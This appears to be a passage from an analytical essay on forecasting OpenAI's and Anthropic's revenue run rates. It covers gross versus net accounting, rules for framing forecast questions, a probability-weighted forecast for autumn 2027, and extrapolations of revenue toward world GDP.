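In early 2026, Epoch AI extended the trends in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported run rates and projected that Anthropic would pass OpenAI in August. In a shorter version of the analysis, it called this "an aggressive way to forecast revenues". The projection had Anthropic growing 10-fold a year, but its growth since July 2025 had been 7-fold a year, which would have delayed the crossing until December. The companies expected even slower growth in 2026, about 2.2-fold at OpenAI and at most 4-fold at Anthropic. One reader commented that Anthropic would be lucky to catch up by the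 end of the year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was closer when he said in December 2025 that passing OpenAI within a year was "maybe even the most likely world" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic did so in about four months. In early April, Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* compared Anthropic's $30 billion with roughly $24 billion at OpenAI. The "aggressive" projection had put the crossing four months too late, and by the end of October Anthropic's run rate was nine times its level at the start of the year.

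In April, the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI still depended on accounting, because Anthropic reports its partner sales gross and OpenAI reports its sales through Microsoft net. To compare the two, a forecaster has to estimate how much each company's figure would change under the same accounting method.

Anthropic's draft share-sale prospectus shows that about $2.16 billion of its 2025 revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon and Google, according to 龙's article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on reporting by Reuters. The two cloud companies kept about $351 million of that, or 16 cents of each dollar. Their share was 7.6% of Anthropic's total revenue, inside the 6–10% range that a source had given Axios. For OpenAI, counting revenue gross adds up to $8 billion in April and $20 billion in September.

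| Anthropic and OpenAI, $ billion | Early April 2026 | End of September 2026 | Latest (October and November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | 30 and 24 | 71 and 50 | 81 and 50 |
| Both net | 28 and 24 | 66 and 50 | 75 and 50 |
| Both gross | 30 and 32 | 71 and 70 | 81 and 70 |

The $71 billion comes from 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October. Steady growth between July and October would have put the run rate nearer $75 billion in September. The last column assumes that OpenAI's partner sales, like its run rate, have not changed since then.

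On gross figures, OpenAI was still ahead in early April. Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in May, so it had overtaken OpenAI within weeks. OpenAI then nearly caught up, and at the end of September the two were $1 billion apart, less than the rounding in either figure. The difference in accounting changed the date when Anthropic first took the lead by only a few weeks, because Anthropic was growing so much faster. In September, when their growth rates were more similar, the accounting determined whether there was a gap at all.

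### Working rules

1. Write the scope, the source and the date into the question. "How big will the AI market be in 2027?" has defensible answers from tens of billions of dollars to $4 trillion. "What total will Gartner publish for 2027 in its first forecast of 2028?" has one. The question should also state what happens if the publisher changes its definition, for example that the scorer removes any new category that Gartner lists separately.

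2. State whether the question asks for a run rate or for revenue earned over a period. Cotra's $17 billion was right for one and wrong for the other. Peers, in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, complains that annualized revenue isn't quite what investors need to know. Even the run rates are not alike, since a company can build one on a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own.

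3. Take the growth rate from one series whose scope has not changed. Britain's AI sector grew 68% in 2024 by its headline figure and about 30% among companies that were already on the list.

4. Check whether the publisher has revised the base year. Gartner raised its figure for 2025 by 19% in four months. Company accounts usually change much less. Anthropic first put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, as Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reported, and its amended filing gave $16.956 billion, a revision of 1%. If a publisher does raise its base, forecasters should raise any forecast of the level by the same percentage and leave the growth rate alone.

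5. Never combine the level from one publisher with the level from another. TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimates OpenAI's run rate from its own data. It has $44.5 billion in late August and $56.25 billion in late November, an increase of 26%. The reported figures are just over $40 billion and about $50 billion, an increase of up to 25%. The two sources agree on growth, although their November levels are 12% apart. Going from TickerTrends' August figure to the reported November one gives 12%, and doing the reverse gives 41%.

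6. Convert between scopes only with deductions that have a stated size and source. Dubach's $389 billion for phones and PCs meets this standard, and his unexplained $232 billion does not. Deductions also change over time. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon and Google was 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. At 16 cents per dollar, the correction from gross to net grows from about 2% to 5% to 8%, so using the latest one for every year would understate past revenue and overstate growth.

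7. Choose the series that fits the question: capital expenditure for executives' expectations, revenue for how useful AI is to paying customers now, adoption rates for how far it has spread, and GDP for slow effects on the whole economy. The fall in OpenAI's growth this autumn, for instance, is evidence about its current products and says almost nothing about American productivity.

### A forecast of combined revenue for autumn 2027

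This forecast is for the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in a year's time, with each company counting revenue as it does today. The latest figures are $81 billion for Anthropic on 31 October, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November, so the starting point is about $131 billion. To keep the dates consistent, the forecast adds Anthropic's run rate on 31 October 2027 to OpenAI's at the end of November 2027.

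Combined revenue has grown from $105 billion to $131 billion since August, which is 2-fold to 3-fold growth per year, depending on how one matches the dates. Growth rates measured over short periods are noisy. For example, Anthropic's run rate rose 9% over August and September together, which is 1.7-fold per year, and 14% in October alone, which is 4.9-fold per year.

| | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Combined ($ billion) | Probability |
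|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 81 | 50 | 131 | |
| Growth of 1.5 times | 147 | 50 | 197 | 25% |
| Growth of 2 times | 195 | 67 | 262 | 40% |
| Growth of 3 times | 293 | 100 | 393 | 35% |

The first row covers any result below $225 billion, the second $225–320 billion, and the third anything higher. The split between the two companies in each row is only one way to reach that row's total. The probabilities are judgements and imply a median of about $280 billion.

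Growth would be 1.5-fold if OpenAI stayed flat for a year and Anthropic grew 1.8-fold. OpenAI's flat autumn could continue, and most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic writes in its prospectus, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time", as Kahn reports. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes a warning in the November filing that growth may slow sharply. The third quarter was also the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars than in the one before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read*.

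In the middle row, Anthropic keeps up its average pace since July, about 2.4-fold a year, and OpenAI grows by a third. This requires a continued flow of better models and some recovery at OpenAI, but no new breakthrough. OpenAI says its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Doubling from this size would be rare, but Nvidia's data centre sales more than doubled in the year to October 2026, from an annualized $205 billion.

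Tripling would probably require another step like the one coding agents produced in early 2026. You and Bye suggest this could come from agents that can complete large projects or agents that can do office work far beyond coding. Anthropic's October jump fits the pickup Mowshowitz predicted and is slight evidence for tripling.

Anthropic's contracts give some evidence of what its managers expect. It owes about $70.7 billion for computing capacity and related items in the year to September 2027. In the third quarter it spent 58% of its revenue on computing. At that share, $70.7 billion would correspond to revenue of about $122 billion over those 12 months. To earn that much, Anthropic would need to grow about 2.7-fold in the year from a run rate of $71 billion. This inference is rough, because Anthropic may buy more computing than it has committed to. It also had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's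 count, so it can afford to let the share rise for a while.

A 2025 estimate by Epoch AI gives a rough ceiling. It assumed that about 20% of the world's $110 trillion GDP comes from work that people could do remotely, that AI could make this work 10% more productive, and that AI companies could keep 10% of the gain. That gives $110,000 billion × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = $220 billion. Growth of 1.5 times stays below this. The other two rows would require productivity gains of about 12% and 18%, with everything else the same. Both seem possible for models much better than those of 2025, so the estimate makes tripling less likely but doesn't rule it out.

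Forecasters, including the companies themselves, have underestimated this number year after year, which is a reason to give the top row a lot of weight. But growth has slowed since August, and it usually slows as companies get larger. Someone who trusts the recent trend more than the record of underestimates might swap the 25% and the 35%, which would lower the median to about $255 billion.

### What a change of accounting would do to the answer

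Suppose OpenAI starts to count the full price of its partner sales, and the ratio of its gross to net figures stays at September's 1.4. Or suppose Anthropic switches to net reporting and its figure falls by 7.6%.

| Combined run rate, $ billion | As each reports now | Both net | Both gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 131 | 125 | 151 |
| Growth of 1.5 times | 197 | 186 | 217 |
| Growth of 2 times | 262 | 247 | 289 |
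| Growth of 3 times | 393 | 371 | 433 |

If neither company's sales rose over the year, OpenAI's switch alone would produce apparent growth of 15%. In the middle row, it would make a doubling look like growth by a factor of 2.2. These effects are much smaller than the difference between the rows, so accounting is not the main source of uncertainty about the level.

The accounting basis matters more for questions with a threshold. You and Bye consider $300 billion a significant mark. If combined revenue passes it within a year and benchmark scores also keep rising, they think AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops. Spreading the middle row's 40% evenly on a log scale between $225 billion and $320 billion gives a 42% chance of exceeding $300 billion on the current basis. The chance is 53% on gross figures and 36% on net figures. Switching from the current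 basis to gross figures therefore changes the most likely answer from no to yes, even though customers buy the same things.

This is a realistic possibility because OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 and investors have already asked for a gross figure. Before Anthropic filed, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators would look closely at Anthropic's choice between gross and net, and that the outcome would decide whether its public accounts resembled its run rates. The accounts did resemble the run rates, but OpenAI has not yet gone through the same review.

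Confusing a run rate with a year's revenue would distort a forecast more than either switch. If the combined run rate doubles smoothly from $131 billion to $262 billion over a year, the two companies' revenue for that year will be 131 ÷ ln 2, or $189 billion, which is 28% less than the run rate at the end of the year.

### Tripling until AI is as large as the world economy

The arithmetic is correct in You and Bye's extrapolation, in which revenue that triples every year matches today's world GDP in about six years. World GDP is about $110 trillion, which is 840 times $131 billion. Growing that much takes ln 840 ÷ ln 3 = 6.1 years, which leads to the end of 2032. If the world economy also grows 5% a year in current dollars, the date is about three months later.

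| Yearly growth | Years from $131 billion to $110 trillion |
|---|---|
| 4.4-fold (2026 so far) | 4.5 |
| 3-fold | 6.1 |
| 2-fold | 9.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 16.6 |
| 1.3-fold | 25.7 |

The last row uses the median growth rate that Epoch AI found for companies growing from $10 billion to $100 billion. Starting from the gross $151 billion instead of the net $125 billion brings the date forward by only two months. The growth rate affects the date far more, and nobody knows what it will be beyond the next few quarters.

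The calculation does support You and Bye's conditional conclusion that growth must slow unless AI transforms the economy. It also gives earlier milestones that forecasters can check. You and Bye note that if the same trend continued, the top developers would match the largest technology companies in one to two years and the annual growth of the world economy in less than four.

You and Bye's calculation assumes that revenue will keep tripling, so it can't support any estimate of the probability that AI will transform the economy. It also compares revenue with GDP, which measures value added, without accounting for how the two are related.

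The extrapolation also doesn't account for where customers would get the money. If AI companies kept 10% of the value they created, as in Epoch AI's estimate, revenue of $110 trillion would require $1,100 trillion of value, ten times today's world economy. If the economy stayed its current size, that revenue would equal nearly all of the world's income. The trend could continue only if AI multiplied output several times or took over most of production. The revenue data provide no evidence on whether either will happen, because they come from a period when the two companies' revenue was about a thousandth of world GDP.

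You and Bye also describe how a maturing industry slows, from tripling each year to doubling, then to growth of 50% and then 20–30%. Starting from $131 billion, with 25% growth from the fourth year on, combined revenue would be about $2.3 trillion after six years, or 2% of today's world GDP. Tripling every year would instead give $95 trillion. Both paths reach $393 billion in autumn 2027, so a tripling by then would not show which path the industry is on. By autumn 2028, the slowing path reaches $786 billion and the constant one $1.2 trillion.
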